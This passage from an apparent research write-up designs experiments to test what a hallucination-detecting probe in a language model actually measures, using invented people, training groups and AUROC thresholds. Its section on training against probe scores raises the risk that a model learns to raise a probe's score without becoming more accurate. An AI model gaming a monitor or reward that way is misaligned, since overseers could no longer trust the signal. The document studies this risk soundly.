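Some claimed mechanisms predict a specific error rate. If a model has no information about a question and the correct option is in a random position, it will be wrong about 50% of the time with two options and 75% with four. If a high score indicates this kind of ignorance, the error rate among the highest-scoring answers should match these rates. If 90% of these answers are wrong with two options, the score is detecting something that misleads the model, such as a strong false association. Partial knowledge would lower the error rate, so the test works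 best on facts that the model almost certainly lacks.

### Training against the score

A further test is to train a model to produce answers that a probe scores highly, then check whether real errors also fall, since the model could learn to raise its score without becoming more accurate. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) rewarded Gemma 3 12B when probes on a frozen copy of the original model gave its corrections and retractions high scores. The trained model hallucinated 10% less even without help from the probes. The reward probes also selected good corrections about as well from the trained model's activity as from the frozen copy's, though Prasad and colleagues accept that further training might change this.

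### A protocol for a "missing knowledge" detector

Take a hypothetical probe whose developer says that its score is high when the model's weights lack the requested fact. The developer trained it with correctness labels on ordinary trivia. A fair test could use 2,000 invented people with names from one generator, each with a birthplace drawn at random from 1,000 cities. The researchers assign 400 people at random to each of five groups and write training documents for four of them:

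- *Taught*: the documents state the birthplace along with other facts.
- *Withheld*: the documents mention the person equally often but never give the birthplace.
- *Unmentioned*: the person appears in no document.
- *Taught with a false lead*: the documents state the birthplace a few times, and say far more often that the person lives and works in another city.
- *Withheld with a false lead*: the documents repeat the other city and never give the birthplace.

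They train the model on these documents, refit the probe on trivia using the published recipe, and freeze it. Then they ask the model where each person was born.

Before looking at any scores, the experimenters check that the model learned what they intended. It should answer correctly for nearly all taught people. Among taught people with a false lead, they keep only those for whom the model names the wrong city when asked the main question but gives the true birthplace under at least one rewording. A model guessing at random among 1,000 cities would give the true birthplace at least once in 30 rewordings only about 3% of the time, so for the people they keep, the fact must usually be in the weights.

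The table gives the score that each explanation predicts, compared with the score for taught people.

| What the probe reads | Withheld | Unmentioned | Taught, false lead | Withheld, false lead | Result that would defeat the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | High | High | Same | High | Withheld people score like taught ones, or a false lead raises the score of people whose birthplace the model learned |
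| Unfamiliar name | Same | High | Same | Same | Withheld people score as high as unmentioned ones |
| Weak association with the name | High | High | Same | Same | Withheld people score high even with a false lead |
| Falsehood | High | High | High | High | Wrong answers about taught people with a false lead score like right answers about taught people |

The researchers need to decide beforehand what counts as "high" and "same". They might require an AUROC against the taught group of at least 0.75 for "high" and at most 0.60 for "same". With 400 people in each group, chance alone would rarely move an AUROC of 0.5 by more than 0.04. The check will shrink the group with a false lead, so they should start with more people in it. A probe may also respond to several things at once. Some results will then fall between the two limits, and none of the four explanations will fit.

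Another rival explanation is that the probe detects patterns in the text of the answers. For example, a model might name large cities more often when it guesses. The researchers test this by giving the same questions and answers to an observer model that never saw the documents and training a probe on its hidden states. If this probe separates the withheld people from the taught ones as well as the original probe does, the text is enough to explain the result. If it stays near chance, the text does not explain the result.

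The withheld group also allows a check on the experiment. The researchers offer the model two cities for each person in this group, one of them the true birthplace, and compare the scores of its right and wrong guesses. The model has no information about the birthplace, so no internal score should separate right guesses from wrong ones. An AUROC well above 0.5 would mean that the documents had leaked the answers.

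If the missing-fact pattern survives, the researchers next test whether the model uses the signal that the probe detects. They shift the hidden states for taught people along the probe's direction toward the withheld group, by the average difference between the two groups. If the model uses this signal to decide whether to answer, it should decline more often. Shifting the hidden states for withheld people the opposite way should make it decline less often, without making its answers more accurate. Random directions and a direction for name familiarity serve as controls. If the probe's direction has no more effect than these, the mechanism claim fails for that direction, though the probe's score may still be a good indicator of missing facts.

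The last stage uses real people and at least two other models, including one with public training data. The researchers apply the same procedure to three groups: people named in the training text with a birthplace, people named without one, and people who don't appear at all. They match the first two groups by number of mentions. If the developer's claim is right, the second and third groups should both score high. If only the third does, the probe is detecting unfamiliar names in real data, regardless of its results on the invented people.
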